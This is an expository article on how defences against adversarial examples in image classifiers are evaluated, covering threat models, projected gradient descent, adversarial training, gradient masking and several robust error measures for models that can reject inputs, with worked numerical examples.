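# Evaluating defences against adversarial examples: worst-case robust error, adaptive attacks and attacks that maximise model confidence

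## Adversarial examples and what a robust error figure measures

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a photograph of a cat with a faint pattern added to its pixels may be labelled a truck. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of the effect to two independent groups. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks with small malicious changes to the input. The same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave it its name. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and how to test them has become a subject of study itself because, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues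 (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to have tested it badly.

Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input *x* and gives each of *K* classes a probability, written $f_k(x)$ for class *k*, and the probabilities add up to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The ordinary test error is the share of labelled test images on which the prediction is wrong. It can be very low even when adversarial examples lie close to nearly every test image, because harmful changes are rare among random ones. An attacker can still find them by searching deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

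### Threat models

Nobody can defend a classifier against unlimited changes to its input, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. Defenders therefore state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and how far the input may change. The goal may be to cause any wrong classification (an untargeted attack) or to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class (a targeted attack).

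For images, researchers usually limit the permitted change by setting a maximum distance, ε, between the original and the altered picture. Four measures of distance are common. The table gives the limits that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) chose for each in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, with pixel values from 0 to 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

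| Measure | What it limits | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any single pixel value; every pixel may change | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| L2 | the straight-line length of the whole change (square root of the summed squares) | 3 | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 18 | 24 |
| L0 | the number of pixels changed, each by any amount | 15 | 10 |

These limits are a crude proxy for whether an altered input looks the same to a person, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they match real attackers poorly. They argue that a model which fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also insist that an attack must respect the limit the defender stated. If a defender claims robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5, adversarial examples under some other measure may be worth knowing about, but they do not refute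 the claim.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, its weights, the workings of the defence and the gradients, which are the rates at which the outputs change as each pixel changes. A black-box attacker can typically only send inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, following Kerckhoffs' principle that one should assume the attacker knows the system. A defender may not rely on keeping the design secret, but may keep a secret like a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model.

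### Robust error and its one-sided estimate

With a threat model in place, the quantity of interest is the robust error, the share of test inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer. For *N* test inputs $x_n$ with true labels $y_n$, and writing $\hat{y}(x)$ for the model's prediction, the definition that Stutz and colleagues use comes to

$$\text{robust error} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x_n \text{ with } \hat{y}(x_n+\delta) \ne y_n \text{ for some permitted } \delta}{N}.$$

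Here δ is a change to the image, and it is permitted if its size is at most ε. An input counts as an error if even one permitted δ makes the model misclassify it. Because δ can be zero, images that the model misclassifies without any change also count as errors. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

Papers often report an attack success rate instead of robust error, which has a different denominator. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines the success rate over the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and robust accuracy over the full test set. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack fools it on 45 of those, the attack success rate is 45/90, or 50%, and the robust error is 55/100, or 55%.

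Computing this share exactly would mean checking every permitted change to every image. In practice, researchers run an attack, a search procedure that tries to find a bad δ, and count its successes. Anyone can verify a success by feeding the altered image to the model. A failure can mean either that no adversarial example exists within the limit or that the search missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) object in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* that inferring robustness from a failed attack confuses the failure of a heuristic search with a statement about all possible inputs.

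So a measured robust error is a lower bound on the true one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out how unusual this is for machine learning. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, which more test images make more precise. Measured adversarial error is biased downwards, and extra test images do nothing about the bias. They call the shortfall the model's obscurity to an attack *A*:

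$$\text{obscurity}(A) = \text{true adversarial risk} - \text{adversarial risk measured with } A.$$

Two defences can therefore have the same low measured error when one has few adversarial examples and the other has many that the chosen attack fails to find. These missed examples can account for all of a defence's apparent robustness. In the worst case that Uesato and colleagues report, a defence's accuracy fell from 75% to zero when they switched to a better attack.

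Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy over all permitted changes, as in the formula above. But according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the term came to mean accuracy under one particular attack run for a fixed number of steps. The second figure is an optimistic estimate of the first, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

Robust error is also a share of inputs, so it does not measure how fragile the fragile ones are. Jung and Szyller tried to show this by mislabelling 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They chose images near the border between two classes and gave each the label of the runner-up class. After adversarial training, they searched for small changes that would bring back the original label. They succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the model had learned, while an ordinary attack with the same limit had a success rate of 36.82%. The gap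 shows that an average over typical images reveals little about unusual ones. It does not make the ordinary figure wrong, since the images were mislabelled on purpose and selected because their classification was easy to change.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) based both testing and training on it. Under an L∞ limit, PGD works as follows.

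1. Start at a random point within ε of the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of a loss function with respect to the pixels, holding the model's weights fixed. Its sign at each pixel value gives the direction that makes the loss larger.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
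5. Repeat from step 2 for a chosen number of iterations, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and *L* for the loss, each iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big).$$

The procedure increases the loss, but it is still called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing the negative loss. A restart repeats the whole run from a different random point. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

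The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log f_y(x)$, where *y* is the true class. It depends only on the probability of the true class, so raising the loss means lowering that probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 1.20. With ten classes, a probability below 0.1 guarantees an error, because some other class must then have a higher one. Above 0.5 the answer is always right, and in between it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The objective does not depend on which wrong class gains probability or how confident the model ends up, which is harmless as long as the model has to answer every time.

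PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the robust error it measures depends on how many iterations and restarts it uses. On Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, one run of 40 iterations gave a robust error of 6.8%, while 20 restarts of 100 iterations gave 10.7%. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They had started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

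Certificates give an upper bound on robust error. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer on a given input, so robust error cannot exceed the share of inputs that lack a correct and certified answer. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) places true robust accuracy between the share of inputs with correct, certified answers and one minus the attack's success rate over all inputs. This interval can be wide because practical proof methods fail on many inputs that are in fact safe.

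For small networks, it is possible to find where in the interval the true robust error lies. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turned the search for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly. For every test image, the solver returned either an adversarial example or a proof that none existed. The table shows four MNIST networks of the same design, each tested at a different L∞ limit.

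| L∞ limit ε | Error on clean images | Error found by PGD | Exact robust error | Upper bound from the best earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD's shortfall grows from about a quarter of a percentage point to almost ten as the permitted region gets larger. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD is much more likely to miss when an image's nearest adversarial example lies only just inside the limit, which makes sense because there is then little to find. Their results give mixed support to the conjecture about gradient attacks. On a network that had gone through PGD-based adversarial training, with a limit of 0.1, PGD found an error of 9.03%, close to the exact 9.74%. The gap of almost ten points arose on a network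 trained by a different method and at a larger limit. PGD's success on one kind of model is weak evidence that it will work on another, and none of these models was designed to hinder its search. Exact solving cannot replace attacks in general, because the problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks of this type and computing time can grow extremely fast with size. The network in the table has fewer than 5,000 units.

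### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best builds the attack into the training. In adversarial training, the developer makes fresh adversarial examples at every training step and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

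The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the developer could solve both exactly and the final loss were small, the model would be robust by definition. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note. This doesn't guarantee robustness, so the developer still has to test the trained model with attacks, as with any other model.

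Adversarial training has withstood such tests, though the robustness it provides is useful but limited. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 iterations of PGD, a robust error of 54.2%. Athalye and colleagues attacked the method the following year and did not overturn its claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

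### Pooling the results of several attacks

A careful evaluation runs several attacks, and then has to combine them. The order of the operations changes the answer. Suppose there are ten test inputs and three attacks. The first attack fools inputs 1 to 4, the second inputs 3 to 6, and the third inputs 4 to 7. Each has fooled four of ten, so an evaluator who scores every attack separately and reports the best one will write 40%. Yet seven of the ten inputs have a known adversarial example. An evaluator who asks of each input whether any attack broke it will write 70%. With *a* ranging over attacks, the comparison is

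$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathrm{broken}(x_n,a)\ \ \le\ \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\ \max_a\ \mathrm{broken}(x_n,a).$$

The right-hand side is the per-example worst case. It is always at least as large as the left-hand side and is still only a lower bound on the true robust error, so there is no good reason to report the left-hand side alone. A real attacker faces one input at a time and can use any attack that succeeds on it.

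Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example figure, though they note that the best single attack often comes very close to it. Stutz and colleagues found an exception when they ran seven attacks, with 84 restarts in all, on two SVHN models. On a model with conventional adversarial training, the best single run gave an error of 52.1%, and pooling all the runs raised it to 56.0%. The other model used their own method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a model to have low confidence on altered inputs so that it can refuse them. Its error rose from 23.6% for the best single run to 39.1% when pooled. (Both models could refuse inputs, which changes the error formula somewhat but not the conclusion.) CCAT's lead therefore shrinks from 28.5 percentage points to 16.9 when the per-example worst case replaces the best single run. Because different runs broke different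 inputs, a comparison by single attacks would have overstated the advantage of CCAT, which was harder to search for adversarial examples.

Evaluators can also pool adversarial examples across threat models. An SVHN image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of at most 0.03 to each has an L2 length of at most 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. Every change within the L∞ limit in Stutz and colleagues' experiment therefore also satisfies their L2 limit of 2. Yet they report a robust error for CCAT of 39.1% under the L∞ limit and 29.0% under the L2 limit. The L2 figure must be too low, because including the adversarial examples found under the L∞ limit would have raised it to roughly 39% or more. Most likely, the L2 attacks searched less well.

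### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Even a large collection of existing attacks contains only methods that people developed against earlier models, so a new defence can defeat all of them without being secure. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) illustrates this with a toy cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, where the known attack shifts it back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 defeats the known attack but makes the cipher no safer, because the attacker will shift back by 14 instead. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after seeing the finished defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use.

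Gradient masking is the most common way for a defence to resist standard attacks without being robust. Athalye and colleagues, quoting earlier work, say that a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients". PGD relies on gradients, so it can fail against such a defence even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen, often without the designer intending it. A processing step may have no derivative or a misleading one, randomness in the model may make each gradient a noisy sample, or the computation may be so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Adaptive attackers can work around each of these. If a defence first cleans the image with a non-differentiable filter, they run the filter normally in the forward pass but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, they average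 the gradient over many draws.

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues list sanity tests for signs of gradient masking. Each test is a comparison whose correct outcome follows from logic, so a different outcome points to a faulty attack.

- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones. Many small steps with a fresh gradient each time should do at least as well as one large step. If they do worse, the iterative search is probably getting stuck.
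- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker has everything that a black-box attacker has, and more. If methods that never use the gradient find adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradient is probably misleading.
- Unbounded attacks fail. With no limit on the change, an attacker can swap in a picture of another class, so success should reach 100%.

A perturbation limit of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so no model can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this to question an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7. An evaluation is also suspect if raising the limit produces no more successful attacks, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.

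Passing the tests is much less informative than failing them. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some worthless defences would satisfy all of them, and note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, among the strongest defences they knew, does not. The checklist is still used as a reference. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it as the reason for using AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with fixed settings. AutoAttack provides the variety of attacks and the convergence checks that the checklist calls for, but because its settings are fixed, it is not adapted to the defence being tested.

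## Robust error when the model may refuse to answer

The formula for robust error assumes that the model always answers, but in many uses it can decline. A system that reads road signs can hand control back to the driver when its confidence is low, and a system that reads scans can leave a difficult one to a doctor. The simplest way to allow this is to set a confidence threshold, τ. The model answers if its confidence is at least τ and otherwise rejects the input. The reject option is decades older than adversarial examples. In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) credit it to a 1970 paper by Chow.

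The standard formula for robust error counts each answer as right or wrong, so it does not cover rejections. An evaluator could ignore the rejection threshold and score only the class with the highest probability, but the error would then include wrong predictions that the user never sees because the model rejects the input. Counting every rejection as a mistake is no better, because refusing to answer could then never lower the measured error.

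Ten made-up test inputs are enough to show how much depends on the choice.

- On three inputs, the model gives the right answer, with confidence above the threshold, under every permitted change.
- On two inputs, it answers correctly when the image is clean, but an attacker can produce a wrong answer above the threshold.
- On four inputs, it also answers correctly when the image is clean. An attacker can change the top class, but only with confidence below the threshold, so the model rejects the altered image. The smallest change that leads to a rejection is 5% of the budget ε.
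- On the last input, the top class is wrong even without an attack. The confidence stays below the threshold under every permitted change, so the model always rejects it.

The standard robust error, which ignores the threshold, is 7/10. An attacker can change the top class on six inputs, and the model gets a seventh wrong without any attack. But the attacker can make the user see a wrong answer on only two of the ten inputs.

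Researchers have long studied rejection without an attacker, under the name of selective classification. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, compare two ways of scoring a model that sometimes refuses. Selective risk is the number of accepted mistakes divided by the number of accepted inputs. Generalized risk, which they introduced, divides the same number by all inputs. For a patient whose scan the model has accepted, selective risk is the more relevant score, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong. Generalized risk gives the chance that any scan entering the system ends in an unnoticed mistake. A model can usually lower its selective risk by rejecting more inputs, but this also lowers its coverage, the share of inputs that it accepts, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under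 the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out. With an attacker, the evaluator must still choose between these denominators. Scoring is also harder because each test input now stands for a whole region of permitted versions, and the model may accept some of them and reject others.

### Thresholded robust error

Stutz and colleagues divide by the number of accepted inputs. They evaluate in two stages and fix the threshold τ in the first, before using any adversarial examples. They treat acceptance as a detection test in which the correctly classified clean images are the positives. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these images that the model accepts, and they choose τ so that the TPR is at least 99%.

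To do this, they set aside the last 1,000 test images, sort the model's confidences on those it classifies correctly, and take the threshold τ from the sorted list. Suppose the model classifies 970 of the 1,000 correctly. It may reject at most nine of those 970, since rejecting ten would lower the TPR to 98.97%, so τ is the tenth-lowest confidence. For CCAT on SVHN, the threshold was about 0.6. They run their attacks on the first 1,000 test images, which are not used to set τ.

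Because the threshold depends only on clean images, a developer cannot tune it to the attacks in the evaluation, and every model has to meet the same requirement on ordinary inputs. However, only about ten images determine the threshold, so on fresh images the model may well reject 0.5% or 1.5% of those it classifies correctly instead of 1%. The procedure also doesn't limit how many of the clean images it misclassifies a model can reject.

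Not all papers use 99%. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, 2022) reports accuracy at 95% TPR. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) lets the model reject 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST but 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. A model that is allowed to reject more clean images can also reject more adversarial examples, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the TPR is the same.

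In the second stage, Stutz and colleagues attack the model. An input counts as an error if some permitted version of it gets a wrong answer with confidence of at least τ. They divide by the number of inputs that have any accepted version at all. Let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence on *x*, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The thresholded robust error is then

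$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\ c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\ \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n]}{\sum_{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}.$$

The maximum in the numerator runs only over versions of the input that pass the threshold τ. If no version passes, the input adds nothing to the numerator. With τ = 0, every version passes, and the formula reduces to standard robust error.

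In the example, nine of the ten inputs have an accepted version, since the model accepts them when they are clean. The attacker can get a wrong answer past the threshold on two of these nine, so the thresholded robust error is 2/9, or 22%.

The figure 2/9 is the share of answerable inputs on which an attacker can force an accepted mistake. It is not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong under attack, as an analogy with selective risk might suggest, because the numerator and the denominator can refer to different versions of the same input. The denominator includes the four inputs on which the attacker can achieve only a rejection, because the model accepts their clean versions. If the attacker submits altered versions instead, the model rejects all four and answers only five inputs, two of them wrongly, so two in five accepted answers are wrong.

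### The estimator and its two special cases

In practice, Stutz and colleagues check two versions of each input: the clean image $x_n$ and one adversarial example $\tilde{x}_n$. If several attacks or restarts have produced candidates, they take the one with the highest confidence, because a model that rejects this one will reject all the others too. They then compute

$$\frac{\sum_{n}\max\{\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x_n)\ne y_n]\,\mathbb{1}[c(x_n)\ge\tau],\ \ \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_n)\ne y_n]\,\mathbb{1}[c(\tilde{x}_n)\ge\tau]\}}{\sum_{n}\max\{\mathbb{1}[c(x_n)\ge\tau],\ \ \mathbb{1}[c(\tilde{x}_n)\ge\tau]\}}.$$

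An input counts as an error if the model gives a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold on either the clean or the altered image, and it counts towards the denominator if the model accepts either image. Stutz and colleagues point out two cases in which the model rejects the clean image and accepts the altered one.

- The model classifies the clean image correctly but with too little confidence, and the attacker finds a version that gets a wrong answer with enough confidence.
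- The model misclassifies the clean image and rejects it, and the attacker raises the confidence in a wrong class until the answer passes.

Both cases add one to the numerator and one to the denominator. This seems right, because the attacker has turned a harmless refusal into a mistake that reaches the user. An evaluator who attacked only the clean images that the model accepted would miss both cases. If the last input in the example were of the second kind, the thresholded robust error would be 3/10 instead of 2/9.

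Stutz and colleagues describe the estimator as an upper bound, assuming the attack is perfect. A perfect attack makes the numerator exact, but the denominator can still be too small, which makes the estimate too high. This happens if the model rejects both $x_n$ and $\tilde{x}_n$ but would accept and correctly classify a third version of the image that nobody checked. Missed adversarial examples make the estimate too low, usually by much more, because the denominator can be wrong only for clean images that the model rejects, and an accurate model with a 99% TPR rejects few clean images. So it is safer to read the figure as a lower bound, like any other measured robust error.

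### False positive rate and area under the ROC curve

Work on detecting attacks usually reports other quantities, such as the false positive rate (FPR). In the detection test described above, the negatives are successful adversarial examples made from images the model had classified correctly, and the FPR is the fraction of these examples that get past the threshold. Stutz and colleagues report the FPR in their supplement, but they prefer thresholded robust error because the FPR leaves out images that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

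On CIFAR-10, for example, they attacked a normally trained network under an L∞ limit of 0.03. Its thresholded robust error was 100%, but its FPR was 93.0%. The seven-point difference comes from images that the network misclassified before any attack, which the FPR does not count as successful attacks. The FPR therefore also omits the second special case above, in which the attacker raises the confidence of a misclassified and rejected image above the threshold. Adding the ordinary clean error to the FPR does not include this case, because the model rejects the clean image. This is why Stutz and colleagues call their measure more conservative than the sum of FPR and clean error.

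The choice of measure can change a comparison between defences. On CIFAR-10 under the same limit, CCAT had a thresholded robust error of 68.4%, against 62.7% for a model that had adversarial training on half of each batch. Their FPRs were 59.9% and 47.6%. CCAT is therefore 5.7 points worse on thresholded robust error but 12.3 points worse on FPR, because the adversarially trained model makes more mistakes on clean images and FPR omits them. On SVHN, where the two models have similar clean error, CCAT's lead is almost the same on both measures. The argument for thresholded robust error does not depend on its being more favourable to CCAT on CIFAR-10. It counts mistakes on clean images because a wrong answer is just as bad for the user when no attacker was involved.

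They object to the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for a different reason. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative. Most of the curve describes thresholds that nobody would use, because they would reject a tenth or a half of the images that the model classifies correctly. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues compared versions of CCAT that differed only in how fast the target confidence falls with distance during training. One version had an area of 0.74 and a thresholded robust error of 43.0%, while another had a smaller area of 0.64 but a much lower robust error of 32.8%.

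Traub and colleagues take nearly the opposite view for selective classification without an attacker. They accept a single threshold for judging one application, but for comparing methods in general they propose a measure that covers all thresholds, the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. They too criticise the area under the ROC curve, because it ignores the underlying classifier's accuracy. For a security claim, a single threshold seems the better basis, since a developer has to deploy one and the attacker will work against it. Results at neighbouring thresholds help show whether the finding depends on a lucky choice. Stutz and colleagues report them for TPRs of 98% and 95%, and found that the looser thresholds lowered robust error only slightly.

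### Robust error with detection

The second measure keeps all inputs in the denominator. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes $f(x)$ for the output of the whole system, which is either a class or the symbol ⊥ for a rejection. For *N* test inputs, the robust error with detection is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_n)\ne y_n\ \text{ or }\ f(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}\big].$$

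The system succeeds on an input if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every permitted altered version, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. Rejecting a clean image therefore counts as an error, but rejecting an altered one does not. Without the condition on clean images, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Stutz and colleagues exclude such a system through the 99% TPR rule.

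In the example, the two inputs with accepted mistakes also count as errors here. The last input counts as a third error because the model rejects it when it is clean, so the robust error with detection is 3/10.

Whether the last input should count is debatable. The model would have got it wrong, so refusing was the best it could do, but the refusal counts as much as an undetected wrong answer. However, a user who submits an ordinary image and gets no answer has not been helped. Thresholded robust error drops the input, so it counts neither for nor against the model.

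For most models, this disagreement has little effect on the result. Both measures count an input as an error if the model accepts and misclassifies any version of it. Robust error with detection also counts the remaining inputs whose clean version the model rejects, and its denominator keeps the inputs that the model rejects in every version. It is therefore never lower than the thresholded figure for the same model and threshold, and the difference is at most the share of clean inputs that the model rejects. In the example, the model rejects 10% of the clean inputs and the figures differ by 7.8 points. If it rejected 2%, they would differ by at most two points.

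### When rejection has a cost

Neither measure penalises rejecting an altered image, however small the alteration. Chen and colleagues object that refusals usually cause problems in practice. If a self-driving system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, it may be unable to choose a response, and a person has to step in. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can exploit this. In their example, CCAT on MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.4, the model rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust error with detection of 24.5%. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one altered version with a change no larger than 0.02, one-twentieth of the limit.

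Their remedy is to count a rejection as an error if the change is small. They choose a fraction α between 0 and 1 and define

$$R(\alpha)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\max\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n],\ \ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}]\Big\}.$$

For perturbations up to a fraction α of the budget, the system must answer correctly, and a rejection counts as an error. For larger perturbations, up to the full budget, it may answer correctly or reject. Plotting the robust error *R*(α) against α gives the robust error curve. The curve never falls as α grows, because a larger α only adds ways to fail.

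Both ends of the curve are existing measures. At α = 0, the first maximum covers only the clean image, so the system must classify that image correctly but may reject everything else, which gives robust error with detection. At α = 1, the first maximum covers the whole budget, so every rejection counts as an error. The second maximum is then redundant, because an accepted mistake is also an output other than $y_n$, and the result is what Chen and colleagues call standard robust error. The curve is flat for a model that never rejects.

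Stutz and colleagues also use the name "standard" robust error, but for the figure at τ = 0, where the model has to answer every time. The two figures can differ for a model with a reject option. If an attacker can lower the model's confidence below the threshold but cannot change its correct top class, the input counts as an error at α = 1, because the model refuses, but not at τ = 0, because the top class is still right. So the figure at α = 1 is always at least as high as the one at τ = 0. In the ten-input example both are 7/10, but only because the model never rejects the three inputs that it always gets right. If an attacker could push one of those below the threshold, the figure at α = 1 would rise to 8/10, while the figure at τ = 0 would stay at 7/10.

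The example's curve starts at 3/10 at α = 0, jumps to 7/10 at α = 0.05 and stays there up to α = 1. It jumps because four more inputs have a rejected version within the range where the model must answer. The reject option prevented errors on four inputs under robust error with detection, but requiring correct answers within a twentieth of the budget removes that whole benefit.

An evaluator needs two kinds of attack to measure the curve. Chen and colleagues prove that *R*(α) does not change if the first maximum counts only rejections, since the second already covers every accepted mistake. The evaluator therefore uses one attack to find a rejection within αε, usually by driving the confidence down, and another to find an accepted mistake anywhere within ε, which requires driving up the confidence in a wrong class. If either attack is weak, the measured curve is too low.

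### Total robust loss

A user who can put a price on rejection can reduce the curve to a single number. Let $\ell(r)$ be the cost of rejecting an image after a change of size *r*, on a scale where an accepted mistake costs 1. Chen and colleagues assume that the cost never rises with *r*. A model ought to be able to classify a barely altered image, while for a heavily altered one rejection may be the best option available. For each input, the attacker causes either an accepted mistake or a rejection, whichever costs more, and the total robust loss is the average over inputs:

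$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\max\big\{\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}],\ \ \mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)=\bot]\;\ell(\|\delta\|)\big\}.$$

If the attacker cannot produce a mistake that passes the threshold, the most damaging alternative is the smallest change that makes the model refuse. The loss on an input is therefore 1 if an accepted mistake exists. Otherwise, it is the loss assigned to the smallest change that makes the model refuse, or zero if no change does.

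Chen and colleagues use two kinds of rejection loss. A step loss is 1 for changes up to a fraction α₀ of the budget and 0 for larger changes, so the total robust loss equals the height of the curve at α₀. In the example, it is 0.3 for α₀ = 0 and 0.7 for α₀ = 0.05. A ramp loss falls gradually with the size *r* of the change, as $(1-r/\epsilon)^t$. With *t* = 1 the fall is linear, and each of the four inputs that the model rejects after a change of 5% of the budget adds 0.95. The two inputs that the model accepts and misclassifies add 1 each, as does the last input, so the total robust loss is (3 + 4 × 0.95)/10 = 0.68.

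The same number follows from the curve. If the cost is 1 for a clean image and 0 at the full budget, then $L=-\int_0^1 R(\alpha)\,d\ell(\alpha\epsilon)$, which for a ramp cost becomes

$$L=t\int_0^1 R(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha.$$

For *t* = 1, this is the area under the curve, here 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.68. A larger *t* gives more weight to small changes. Chen and colleagues measured the curve at only ten values of α, with none between 0.5 and 1, and filled the gaps with straight lines. A larger *t* also reduces the influence of this shortcut, because the upper half of the range carries half the weight for *t* = 1, a quarter for *t* = 2 and about 6% for *t* = 4. They put the results for *t* = 2 and *t* = 4 in their main comparison.

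The total robust loss distinguishes between models that score the same on the earlier measures. Suppose the model rejected the four inputs only when the change reached 80% of the budget, instead of 5%. The thresholded robust error would still be 2/9 and the robust error with detection would still be 3/10, but the ramp loss with *t* = 1 would drop from 0.68 to 0.38, because each of the four rejections would have a loss of 0.2.

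Shah and colleagues start from Chow's idea of a fixed penalty *d* for every rejection. They work with two classes and take *d* to be less than 0.5, because a random guess is wrong half the time and rejecting at a higher penalty would never be worthwhile. Under attack, an input's penalty is 1 if some permitted change leads to an accepted mistake, *d* if the attacker can cause only a rejection, and 0 otherwise. For the ten inputs, the average penalty is (2 + 5*d*)/10, or 0.3 with *d* = 0.2. The penalty for a rejection is the same however large the change is, and even if the input is unchanged. This suits a clinic where every refused scan goes to the same doctor for the same fee. Chen and colleagues' penalty, which falls as the change grows, is a better fit for a road-sign reader, which should be able to classify a sign that is almost unaltered.

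### What each denominator hides

The table breaks the example down by group and gives the amount that each input in a group adds to each measure.

| Inputs | Number | Standard (τ = 0) | Thresholded | With detection (α = 0) | Curve at α = 0.05 | Ramp loss, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right and accepted | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted mistake possible | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
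| Wrong only below the threshold | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
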